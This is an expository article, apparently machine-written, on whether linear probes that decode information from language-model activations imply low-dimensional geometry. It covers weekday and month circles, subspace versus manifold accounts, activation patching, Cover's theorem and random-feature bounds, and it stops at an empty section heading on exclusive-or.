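# Whether probes decode information from representations that lack low-dimensional structure

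## Probes, geometry and patching: the background

A probe is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict a property of a neural network's input from the network's internal activity. For example, researchers might feed a language model thousands of sentences that mention a day of the week, record the numbers inside the model as it processes each sentence, and fit a simple classifier that guesses the day from those numbers alone. Such classifiers often work, and neuroscientists use the same method on brain recordings. People have tended to conclude from this success that the network represents the property in a simple geometric form, such as a direction, a flat plane or a smooth curve. Whether this follows is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one.

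### Activation vectors and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token position, called an activation vector. In a mid-sized model, this list has a few thousand numbers. If each number is treated as a coordinate, the vector is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and the vectors from many sentences form a cloud of points. The "geometry" of a representation refers to the shape of such a cloud.

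Most of the work on language models looks at the residual stream, the running vector that each position carries from layer to layer. A layer of a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, adds to this vector and does not replace it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the update, without the normalisation steps, as

next r = r + attention(r) + MLP(r)

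Attention brings in information from other positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the vector at a single position. Because the model adds all their outputs into one sum, the vector at the word "Monday" contains the day along with whatever else the model has computed about the sentence, and a probe has to isolate one variable from the rest.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

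A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of the activation vector by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. To decode the day of the week, it does this with seven sets of weights, one for each day, and picks the day with the highest total. Each set of weights is a direction in activation space, so a linear probe can use only how far a point lies along a few fixed directions. A nonlinear probe uses a more flexible model, often a small neural network, and can also learn curved boundaries, such as one between points inside and outside a shell. In both cases, the network under study stays fixed while the probe trains.

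Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes as a general tool and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a system. A probe has its own trainable parameters, but training it does not change the representations it measures.

Researchers score a probe on held-out data, inputs it did not see in training. For categories such as weekdays, the usual score is accuracy. For quantities such as a year or a position, it is R², which is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the mean. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the mean. On held-out data, R² can also be negative. Holding data out is essential because activation spaces are so large. When there are more dimensions than training examples, a linear probe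 can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Alain and Bengio ran into this problem with Inception v3, an image classifier whose first layers have a few million features each, and dealt with it by training probes on a random subset of the features.

Even a good held-out score needs a baseline. Alain and Bengio put probes at every stage of a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits. The probes' test error still fell from 8% to 2% across the random layers, with the largest gain at the first ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The network had learned nothing about digits, but its random nonlinear transformation of the pixels made the digits easier to classify. So a variable should count as "decodable" only if a probe predicts it on held-out data better than suitable controls do, such as the same probe trained on an untrained copy of the network or with shuffled labels.

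A linear probe measures how accessible information about the label is to a linear readout, and that accessibility can rise while the amount of information falls. No layer can hold more information about the label than the input does, since each layer is computed from the one before. Yet in ResNet-50, a deeper image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block.

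### Describing a shape

A subspace is a flat slice of activation space spanned by a few directions, such as a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. A manifold is a smooth set of points that may curve, such as a loop or a bent sheet. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, and its linear dimension is the number of directions needed to contain it in a flat subspace. A loop has an intrinsic dimension of one however it bends, but its linear dimension is two if it lies flat in a plane and a hundred if it twists through a hundred directions.

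Much published work on geometry describes centroids rather than individual points. A centroid is the mean activation vector of all inputs that share one value of the variable, so the days of the week have seven centroids. Averaging removes the variation that comes from the rest of the sentence, so the result can look much tidier than the raw cloud. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) measured this variation in Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open-weight model from Meta. The seven weekday centroids lie roughly on a ring. In ordinary web text, activation vectors for the same day scatter over a typical distance of 0.65 ring radii, while the spacing between neighbouring days is 0.90. Most of that scatter comes from the preceding text, which shifts all seven days together. Subtracting this shared shift reduces the scatter to 0.23.

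Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to look at clouds like these. It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction comes with an eigenvalue, the variance along it. The participation ratio condenses the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … into one effective number of dimensions:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

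The participation ratio is k when k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, and close to 1 when one eigenvalue is much larger than the others. If the centroids for the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a flat circle, two eigenvalues are equal and the ratio is 2. If the centroids are all equally far from each other, six eigenvalues are equal and the ratio is 6. A linear probe can distinguish the days perfectly in either arrangement. The ratio counts linear directions but doesn't measure curvature, so a ring and a filled disc both have a ratio of 2.

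In superposition, a model stores more features than its representation space has dimensions, using directions that overlap instead of being orthogonal. This works as long as few features are active at once, because the overlaps then cause little interference.

### Activation patching

Probes only observe. To find out whether an activation matters for what the network does next, researchers change it and look at the output, and the most common way of doing so is activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

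1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the right continuation is "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes "The Colosseum is in", for which the right continuation is "Rome".
3. In the patched run, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen place the researcher overwrites the activation with the saved one from the clean run and lets the computation continue.

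If the output moves towards "Paris", the copied activation carried something that helps produce that answer. The researcher can then repeat the procedure at every layer and position to map where the relevant difference is.

To put a number on the movement one usually takes the logits, the raw scores a model assigns to each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities, and subtracts the logit of "Rome" from that of "Paris". The recovery score compares this difference across the three runs:

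recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the clean behaviour. If the difference is +4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and +2 after patching, the recovery score is 6/8, or 0.75. The fraction becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted runs hardly differ, because the denominator is close to zero. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) filters out such pairs in one patching test on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, keeping 229 of 256.

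Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer logits to probabilities because the parts of a transformer add their contributions to the residual stream, so their effects on a logit difference roughly add up too. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Taking the difference between two answers' logits also cancels anything that raises both equally, such as a component that raises the logits of city names in general.

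The direction of copying also matters. Putting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean one was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a circuit whose output requires both of two components, A and B. Restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks the output. A researcher who tried only the restoring direction would wrongly conclude that A plays no part in the circuit.

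Ablation removes a component, for example by overwriting it with zeros or with its average over many inputs, and measures how much the model's performance drops. This erases everything the component carried, whereas patching changes only what differs between the two prompts. Both methods also work on part of a vector, such as its projection onto a chosen subspace.

### Three questions about a weekday

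With these tools, researchers can test whether a probe can decode any given variable, whether its values form a geometric shape, and whether the network uses it. The day of the week is a convenient test case because researchers have studied all three questions for it.

A linear probe can be trained to predict the day of the week from activation vectors at the full stop of sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", then tested on new sentences. Random guessing would be right one time in seven. If the probe gets nearly all of the new sentences right and the controls do not, the day is decodable at that position. This result does not show how the seven groups of activation vectors, one for each day, lie relative to each other.

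If a representation's shape mirrors the variable it encodes, the days of the week should form a cycle, with Monday next to both Sunday and Tuesday. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days in calendar order around a circle. The circle is clearest in the second and third principal components, because the first mostly tracks how strongly the feature is active. A single coordinate, the angle, identifies the day, but the circle spans two directions.

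Calling the weekdays a ring also implies a structure between the days, and the evidence for that structure is disputed. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances along fitted curves of this kind match distances between the model's output distributions, which suggests a continuous scale. Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer activation in Llama-3.1-8B around the weekday ring at constant speed. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, so they interpret the ring as seven separate states arranged in a circle. They caution that low sensitivity has not yet been proven to indicate a distinct state. A ring can therefore be an ordered set of points or a continuous curve, and seven centroids alone are not enough to tell which.

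Intervening on a representation shows whether the network uses it. Given "Two days from Monday is", a researcher replaces Monday's position on the weekday circle with Thursday's. If the network relies on the circle, its answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday. Engels and colleagues did this in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and in the early layers, changing the circle alone had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation vector. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it solved only 8 of 49 weekday problems, about as many as guessing would, so its circle doesn't support any arithmetic.

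Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?". The model represents the month on a circle at the word "August", but it does not seem to find the answer by rotating six steps around that circle. At layer 18, where the two inputs combine, they could not find a circle for the answer. They instead found an ordinary sum, 6 + 8 = 14, which later layers convert into February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from the plain prompt "6+8=" into month questions, the model gave the month matching the sum about as often as it answers such questions correctly without any intervention. This is compatible with what Engels and colleagues saw in related models, because a circle can carry the information that the month is August while a different mechanism does the addition.

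### How a working probe came to suggest simple geometry

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the habit of inferring geometry from successful decoding back to word vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus that for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if gender were a single direction. Alain and Bengio then showed that the layers of image classifiers become steadily more linearly readable with depth, which suggested that networks develop linear structure even though the training objective rewards it only at the last layer.

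The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Nelson Elhage and colleagues stated it this way in 2022, and later authors have given several formal versions. Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

An experiment with the board game Othello added support for the hypothesis that models represent variables linearly. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a small model that had learned from records of Othello moves. Probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% accuracy, while probes for black against white stones reached only 62–75%. The lower figure had looked like evidence for a nonlinear code, but the board was linearly readable when stones were labelled relative to the player to move. This was a discovery about that model, but it also made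 the general hypothesis harder to refute, since one can always blame a failed linear probe on a badly chosen variable.

A successful linear probe shows that the classes separate along at least one direction, the one given by the probe's weights. People can easily infer from this that the network stores the variable along that direction, but training fits the direction to the probe's task. The points may vary mostly along other directions, and later layers may read the variable from somewhere else. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to state separately whether a feature is linearly decodable and whether the network's later computation uses it, and they hold that probing alone cannot establish use.

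## How subspace and manifold accounts differ

In both the subspace and manifold accounts, an activation vector is a sum of contributions from the features present in the input, and only a few features are present at once. The accounts differ on what a single feature contributes. In the subspace account, a feature contributes a fixed direction, or a small flat set of directions, and only the amount varies. In the manifold account, each value of the feature has its own vector, and these vectors form a curve or a sheet whose layout reflects how the values relate to each other.

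### Features as directions

In 2024 Lewis Smith distinguished two versions of the claim that networks represent features as directions. The strong version says that every feature a network uses is a direction, and the weak version says that some are. One counterexample would refute the strong version, and Lee and colleagues list several, including the circular representation of weekdays and a recurrent network that places token positions on concentric shells. They question whether the weak version counts as a hypothesis, because almost nothing could refute it.

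Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch gave a more precise statement in 2024, using pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". They distinguished three claims: the differences within these pairs all lie in one shared subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a fixed vector can change it. They proved that these claims coincide under a suitable inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. The proof, as Lee and colleagues note, covers only the last layer, where a linear map turns activations into word scores, but most probing happens in the layers before that.

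Without that special inner product, the claims are no longer equivalent. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. A steering vector (a vector added to an activation to change the output) is a displacement in activation space. A probe is a function that takes an activation and returns a number. Computers store both as lists of the same length, but they behave differently when the coordinates change. Suppose someone doubles the first of two coordinates and adjusts the rest of the network to compensate. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), while a probe with weights (1, 1) needs the weights (½, 1) to give the same reading, so the two no longer point in the same direction.

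PCA's ranking of directions depends on how one measures length, but the difference between two class means can be computed without choosing a measure. For the query and key vectors that attention compares, the architecture allows a change of coordinates that leaves the model's outputs the same, so Yao and colleagues conclude that angles measured in those coordinates are not properties of the model.

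A linear feature can also have more than one dimension. A change of coordinates maps planes to planes just as it maps lines to lines, so Yao and colleagues count the weekday circle as compatible with linearity, provided that the feature is the whole plane. This broader subspace account specifies which subspace a feature occupies, but not how the feature's values are arranged within it.

### Features as curved sets of values

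The manifold account starts from the arrangement inside the region. Engels and colleagues called a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if it does not split into lower-dimensional features that are independent of each other or never occur together. The two coordinates of a circle meet neither condition, because they occur together and knowing one narrows the other to two values.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, turned this into a general theory. They write an activation vector as

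activation = Σ (strength of feature f) × (unit vector for the current value of f)

where the sum runs over the features present in the input and the unit vectors of each feature stay inside that feature's own subspace. If the unit vector never changes, the formula reduces to the ordinary linear representation hypothesis. Otherwise the feature has a set of possible values with a distance between any two of them: a single value for "mentions the Eiffel Tower", an interval for years, a circle for dates. The central assumption is that values and unit vectors correspond one to one and continuously. It follows, for any closed and bounded set of values, that the vectors form a shape with the same connectivity, so an interval becomes a curve and a circle becomes a loop, however much either one bends.

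The manifold account adds a requirement of continuity. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, a 2026 paper with closely related definitions, counts any one-to-one map from values to vectors as representing a concept, but only a continuous map produces a manifold. A network could therefore give each year its own unrelated direction and represent the year perfectly without forming a manifold.

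Modell and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that distance along the curve reflects distance between the values it represents. They assume that for nearby values, the cosine similarity of their vectors (the cosine of the angle between the vectors) depends only on the distance between the values and falls as that distance grows. For unit vectors, the squared distance in activation space is 2 − 2 × cosine similarity, so every short step between values is scaled by the same factor in activation space. A path's length is the sum of its short steps, so whole paths also scale by that factor, and the shortest path along the manifold corresponds to the shortest path between the values.

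They tested this on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2, after extracting the year with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The years lay along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. But distances did not match ordinary differences between years, because the curve stretched recent decades. Replacing each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, made the fit nearly linear, with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

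The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the logarithmic scale was chosen after the first one failed. Any curve of finite length fits perfectly if the scale is defined by distance along the curve, so a scale chosen afterwards supports the theory only to the extent that it is simple and has an independent rationale, as the logarithm does. For dates of the year, the original circular scale fitted without adjustment, with a correlation of 0.97, but Modell and colleagues first had to project the embeddings onto a few principal components. They found clear structure in the components they dropped and doubt that it was noise.

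Some variables, such as a belief that assigns a probability to every position in a room, are functions rather than single values. In *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026) extend linear probes to such variables by giving every point of the underlying space its own probe direction. They prove that the shape formed by these directions determines which functions over the space the network can represent linearly.

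In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) model an activation as a sum of points, one from each active manifold. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a ray from the origin. They acknowledge that they use the word "manifold" partly out of convention and partly out of hope, since nobody has established that real representations meet the mathematical definition.

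Subspace and manifold accounts both assume that the representations of different features add together, but this assumption can fail. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) fitted one curve for each of two parameters of a distribution, μ and σ, and combined the curves to predict the centroids for pairs of values. The predictions missed the true centroids, possibly because the parameters interact.

### Predictions for probes, interpolation and interventions

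Under both accounts, linear probes should often work. On the subspace account, a probe measures how far an activation extends along the feature's direction, with some interference from other features. On the manifold account, a probe succeeds if the target quantity is a weighted sum of the manifold's coordinates. For a flat circle, a linear probe can therefore recover the cosine of the angle but not the angle itself. Curvature can also make the probe direction vary across a variable's range. If a representation is straight, separate probes trained on different ranges of the variable all have the same direction. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, however, the probe directions rotated as μ changed, so decoding μ across its whole range required at least two dimensions.

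The two accounts make different predictions about points between two values. In the subspace account, each day has its own direction, so the midpoint of the straight line from Monday's vector to Wednesday's should represent half Monday and half Wednesday. In the manifold account, the days lie on a curve, and the network treats points on that curve as valid days. Moving along the curve from Monday to Wednesday should therefore pass through Tuesday, while the straight line leaves the set of vectors the network normally produces.

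The accounts also differ in how interventions should work. If a variable lies along one direction, adding the same vector raises it by the same amount from any starting point, and adding twice the vector doubles the change. If the days of the week lie on a circle, the vector that turns Monday into Tuesday points in the wrong direction to turn Thursday into Friday. Doubling Monday's vector should strengthen the representation of Monday without changing the day.

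### A loop that fills forty dimensions

A loop with twenty frequencies shows how far decoding and simple geometry can come apart. Let θ be an angle, for example the date as a fraction of the year, and let the activation vector be

x(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, …, cos 20θ, sin 20θ)

The curve has intrinsic dimension 1 because a single number, θ, fixes each position on it and it closes on itself without crossing. Its linear dimension is 40 because no weighted sum of the coordinates stays constant around the loop, so no smaller flat subspace contains it.

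A linear probe with weight 1 on the first coordinate and 0 on the others reads cos θ without error. But if all angles are equally common, each coordinate has variance ½ and no two coordinates correlate, so PCA gives 40 equal eigenvalues. The top two principal components hold only 5% of the total variance (1 of 20), and the participation ratio is 40, the highest possible in 40 dimensions. A researcher who plotted two components would see no sign of a flat circle traced once a year, even though a linear probe can recover one perfectly.

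The 5% depends on how the coordinates are scaled, as Yao and colleagues would predict. Multiplying the first two coordinates by 10 raises their share of the variance to 84%. The linear dimension is still 40, and a linear probe decodes cos θ just as well as before, unless its training penalises large weights.

Distances on the loop are informative only at short range. Points 8.6 degrees apart, or about nine days of the year, are already perpendicular, and points a quarter-turn apart are exactly as far from each other as points on opposite sides. This agrees with Modell and colleagues, who assume a link between distance and similarity only for nearby values and saw that link fail at long range in their own embeddings of dates.

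Straight-line interpolation between x(0°) and x(90°) does not produce x(45°), the vector that represents 45 degrees. The midpoint's first two coordinates are (½, ½), so a probe that reads only those coordinates returns exactly 45 degrees. Yet the midpoint is almost perpendicular to x(45°), with a cosine similarity of −0.07. A later layer that read the first two coordinates would respond as if the angle were 45 degrees, but a layer that used the higher frequencies might not.

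Modell and colleagues suggest that a network might use forty dimensions to represent a single number because extra dimensions let the next layer compute more functions by linear maps alone. For example, the best linear probe for θ, counted from 0 to 360 degrees with a jump at the end, reaches an R² of only 0.61 from a flat circle but 0.97 from the 20-frequency loop. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) explores another possibility, that some of the curvature comes from arranging related concepts in distant parts of the space so that simple maps can compare them.

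A good fit to a shape establishes that one projection of the activations has that shape, but the activations as a whole may have another. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva et al., 2025) starts from a hypothetical shape such as a circle or a line, calculates how far apart its points should be, and looks for a linear projection of the activations that reproduces those distances on held-out data. This finds shapes that PCA misses because they do not lie along the directions of greatest variance. The paper reports that different shapes often get similar scores, and it adds statistical tests to choose between them. Applied to the loop, the method would find a perfect circle, and it would also come close to fitting a straight line, since a linear probe recovers θ itself with an R² of 0.97.

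The ambiguity is worse when a variable has few values. Seven evenly spaced points on the 20-frequency loop, one for each day of the week, are all equally far from one another, so their distances don't reflect the order of the days. A linear map can arrange them around a circle in any order. Testing the probe on new sentences about the same seven days would not reveal this problem. A useful control would shuffle the order of the days, or hold out some values of a variable that has many.

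### Four meanings of "no clean low-dimensional structure"

People use this phrase for at least four different situations, and a linear probe reacts to them differently.

A variable can account for little of the variance in the activations. Suppose the activations have two independent coordinates, the first encodes the variable, and the second has ten times the standard deviation of the first. The activations lie in a plane, but the first coordinate accounts for only about 1% of their variance, and the leading principal component does not capture it.

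In another case, such as the 20-frequency loop, the intrinsic dimension is low but the linear dimension is high. The points are highly organised, but no low-dimensional flat subspace contains them.

The intrinsic dimension itself may be high. For example, if we keep cos θ and sin θ but replace the loop's other 38 coordinates with unrelated random numbers of the same variance, we need 39 numbers to locate a point. PCA still gives exactly the same eigenvalues as for the loop, and the probe for cos θ still works perfectly. Intrinsic dimension can be high because many other variables change at the same time, as in this example, or because the variable of interest needs many coordinates of its own.

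Finally, the centroids may form a tidy curve while single activations scatter widely around it. The weekday ring in Llama-3.1-8B is a moderate example. How much this harms a probe depends on the direction of the scatter. In the example with 38 random coordinates, averaging over inputs with the same θ yields a perfect flat circle, and the scatter doesn't harm the probe because it lies entirely in directions outside the circle's plane. But if the scatter lies in that plane and has the same variance as the circle, the R² for cos θ drops to 0.5.

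| Set of activations | Variance along the probe's direction | R² of the linear probe | Participation ratio | Intrinsic dimension | Linear dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak coordinate beside a strong one | 1% | 1 | 1.02 | 2 | 2 |
| 20-frequency loop | 2.5% | 1 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Flat circle plus 38 random coordinates | 2.5% | 1 | 40 | 39 | 40 |
| Flat circle with scatter in its own plane | 50% | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

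The probe does worst on a set that lies in a plane and is perfect on the two sets whose variance is spread evenly over 40 dimensions. These figures assume unlimited training data.

### Whether curves reduce to linear features

Defenders of the subspace account can answer evidence of curves by pointing out that a circle can appear when a network stores ordinary linear features that correlate in the data. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a stretch of Wikipedia text. The network had only 1,000 internal dimensions and was designed to give each word a single direction, yet the directions for the twelve months formed a circle.

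The months form a circle because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same passages. PCA on the raw data columns for the twelve months gives the same circle before any training. When features correlate like this, overlap between their directions can help reconstruction, because one feature is some evidence for another, as "December" is for "Christmas". In a smaller test with twelve cyclically correlated features, the network used a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions it used pairs of opposite directions, and with twelve it gave every feature its own direction.

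Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive such shapes mathematically for word embeddings. If how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them, the main patterns of variation are sine and cosine waves around the year, and the slowest pair forms a circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including a sphere's, which explains why language models arrange celestial objects on a sphere. The same derivation also produces faster waves, so a loop with many frequencies is to be expected, although its waves need not all have equal amplitude.

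One result from Karkada and colleagues complicates the reduction. When they removed every sentence in which two months occurred together, the geometry survived at moderate embedding dimensions. They attribute this to a hidden variable that also governs how the months occur with other words. The time of year is an obvious candidate. If so, a continuous variable produces the correlations that were supposed to replace it.

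Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give a more direct version of the reply in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They postulate that every representation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a fixed dictionary. A dictionary's description length is the largest number of features that any single input needs. They prove that if the inputs combine the atomic features richly enough, no other dictionary that describes the representations exactly has a shorter description length, and any such dictionary with fewer features in total has one at least twice as long. They then used a Google text-embedding model to embed all 366 dates from "January 1" to "December 31". Of the 131,072 features in a sparse autoencoder, they picked twelve that responded to months. PCA on the strengths of those twelve features, ignoring their directions, reproduced the curve found in the raw embeddings. Eight colour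 features did the same for 374 colours.

This shows that a curve is compatible with a dictionary of linear features, but not that the dictionary is more fundamental than the curve. Peng and colleagues chose the features by inspection, and a sparse autoencoder can produce such features from an existing curve. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling, where each feature responds to one stretch of the curve and neighbouring features overlap. They observed it in synthetic data built from manifolds. The features for the twelve months would look much the same on either account.

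The curve also appears in the feature strengths. Twelve features cover 366 dates, so any information they hold about the day within a month lies in how strongly they respond. Peng and colleagues' theory likewise implies that the strengths should trace the same shape as the embeddings.

*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) makes a similar defence, arguing that even if the days of the week form a manifold, Monday is still a linearly separable point on it. That is true, but linear separability is a weak condition. Every point on the 20-frequency loop is linearly separable from the rest because all the points lie on a sphere, so separability can't be used to distinguish the subspace and manifold accounts.

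The loop does show a limit of the reduction. The vectors at 41 evenly spaced points on it are nearly perpendicular, and anyone who saw only those would reasonably report 41 separate features. But for a point halfway between two neighbours, the best combination of the neighbours' vectors recovers only 81% of its squared length, and an exact match needs almost all of the 41. A larger dictionary comes closer, but no finite dictionary can reproduce the whole loop exactly with fewer than 40 features active at a time, because any subspace with fewer than the full 40 dimensions meets the loop at 40 points at most.

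For concepts with a handful of values, such as weekdays or months, a list of directions can therefore always replace the curve, so the choice between the two descriptions has to depend on how the network treats the points between those values. A list of directions can only approximate a quantity that varies continuously, and a closer approximation takes more features. Prieto and colleagues allow for such cases by distinguishing features that mark the presence of something in a text from features that encode a value. They use this distinction to explain structured shapes that appear where the data contain no correlations to produce them.

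## Why decoding does not require low-dimensional structure

A linear probe can decode a variable if the variable's values separate along one direction, however the representations are distributed in other directions. Several theorems make this precise, and the earliest are older than language models.

### Counting the labellings a flat boundary can separate

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover published a formula for how many labellings of a set of points a flat boundary can separate. Suppose there are p points in N dimensions and someone labels each of them 0 or 1, which is possible in 2^p ways. The formula requires the points to be in general position, which Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, defines as any N or fewer of them being linearly independent. The number of labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is then

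C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

where (n choose i) is the number of ways to pick i items out of n. A probe that also adds a constant behaves as if it had one more dimension.

The proof adds points one at a time. Every separable labelling of the existing points extends to a new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because shifting that hyperplane slightly can put the point on either side. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so C(p, N−1) labellings extend in both ways. Hence C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1), and repeating this step gives the formula. Cover and Efron trace the geometric form of the theorem to Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826.

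The four corners of a square are a small example. Two coordinates plus a constant make N = 3, so the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. The remaining two give one label to one pair of opposite corners and the second label to the other pair.

In 4,096 dimensions, a common width for mid-sized language models, every labelling of 4,096 points in general position is linearly separable, as are exactly half of the labellings of 8,192 points. The separable fraction drops sharply around 8,192 points, from all but about two in a million with 5% fewer points to only about five in a million with 5% more. Cover (1964) therefore proposed in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* that the natural capacity of a linear classifier is two random patterns per weight.

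These numbers concern points that the classifier has already fitted, but Cover also considered new points. He called a new point ambiguous if some hyperplanes that separate the training points put it in one class and others put it in the other. The lemma behind the proof gives the share of separable labellings that leave a new point ambiguous, C(p, N−1) / C(p, N). For 8,192 points in 4,096 dimensions, this share is about 98%. With ten points per dimension it drops to about 11%, but by then almost no random labelling is separable. Random labels also leave nothing to learn, so any classifier gets half of the new points right on average. Cover's theorem therefore can't explain why a probe succeeds on new sentences with meaningful labels.

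The theorem does apply to held-out data when a variable has only a few values. The seven days of the week, for example, can be divided into two labelled groups in 128 ways. If the seven centroids lie on a flat ring, a linear probe can separate only 44 of these divisions: the 42 in which each group is an unbroken run of days, and the two that put every day in one group. It can separate the weekend from the working week, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days. If the centroids spread out over six dimensions, all 128 divisions are separable. A probe for any of them will also work on new sentences if each sentence's representation is close enough to the centroid for its day. The success of linear probes on arbitrary groupings is therefore evidence that the centroids do not lie in a plane.

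### Random features

A probe can also decode a variable from new data when the network has learned nothing about that variable. In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), Rahimi and Recht proposed passing inputs through random functions and training only a linear model on the resulting features. They designed the functions so that the dot product of two inputs' features approximates a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. In *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (2008), they bounded the test error of networks built from random nonlinear functions in terms of the number of training examples and the number of random functions.

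Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, restate the theory for probes. Their version has three main conditions:

- The kernel is continuous and bounded, and it equals the average product of a random function's values at two inputs.
- No random function ever has an absolute value above some limit K.
- Each of the k variables to be decoded belongs to the kernel's function space, with a norm of at most R. The norm is small for smooth functions and large for functions that change rapidly.

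If the features are d independent random functions, with d at least kK²R²/(εδ), then with probability at least 1 − δ there is a linear readout whose mean squared error, summed over the k variables, is at most ε.

A function that meets the third condition is a weighted average over all the random functions one could draw, so the proof approximates it with a sample average. With d random functions drawn and their weights kept, the squared error for each variable is at most K²R²/d on average over the draws. Markov's inequality then gives a probabilistic bound on the error for a single draw of d functions.

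For one variable with variance 1, cosine features with K² = 2, and R = 3, the theorem guarantees a coefficient of determination of at least 0.9, with 90% probability, from 1,800 random features. Doubling R raises the requirement to 7,200 features. The bound is loose, so fewer may be enough. The guarantee covers all inputs from the same distribution, but it only establishes that good weights exist, and finding them requires enough training examples.

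Nothing in this argument requires the variable to account for much of the activations' variance. Kutluozen and colleagues illustrate this by putting k uncorrelated variables with variance 1 next to M other coordinates, each with variance s² and uncorrelated with the variables. A linear probe reads the variables perfectly. They then run the regression in reverse and predict the activations from the variables, which gives

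reverse R² = k / (k + s²M)

For two variables in a 4,096-dimensional space with equal variance in every dimension, the reverse R² is 0.05%, although the ordinary R² is 1. A low reverse R² doesn't rule out simple geometry, because the reverse regression is also linear and fits curves poorly. For example, the reverse R² for cos θ and sin θ on the 20-frequency loop is only 5%.

A wide random network does not make every variable decodable by a linear probe. Suppose the input is 20 independent random bits, and the variable is whether an odd number of some chosen ten are 1. There are 184,756 ways to choose the ten, and the resulting variables are all uncorrelated. For uncorrelated variables, the R² values of linear probes on d features cannot add up to more than d. With 4,096 features, the average R² over these variables is therefore at most 2.2%, whatever the features are. In the theorem, this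 difficulty appears as a very large norm R.

A random network thus makes smooth functions of its input decodable, but not most complicated ones. Kutluozen and colleagues used a simulation to study how far this holds at realistic widths. If a probe does much better on a trained network than on an untrained copy, training made the variable more accessible but may not have made its representation low-dimensional.

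### A worked example: exclusive-or

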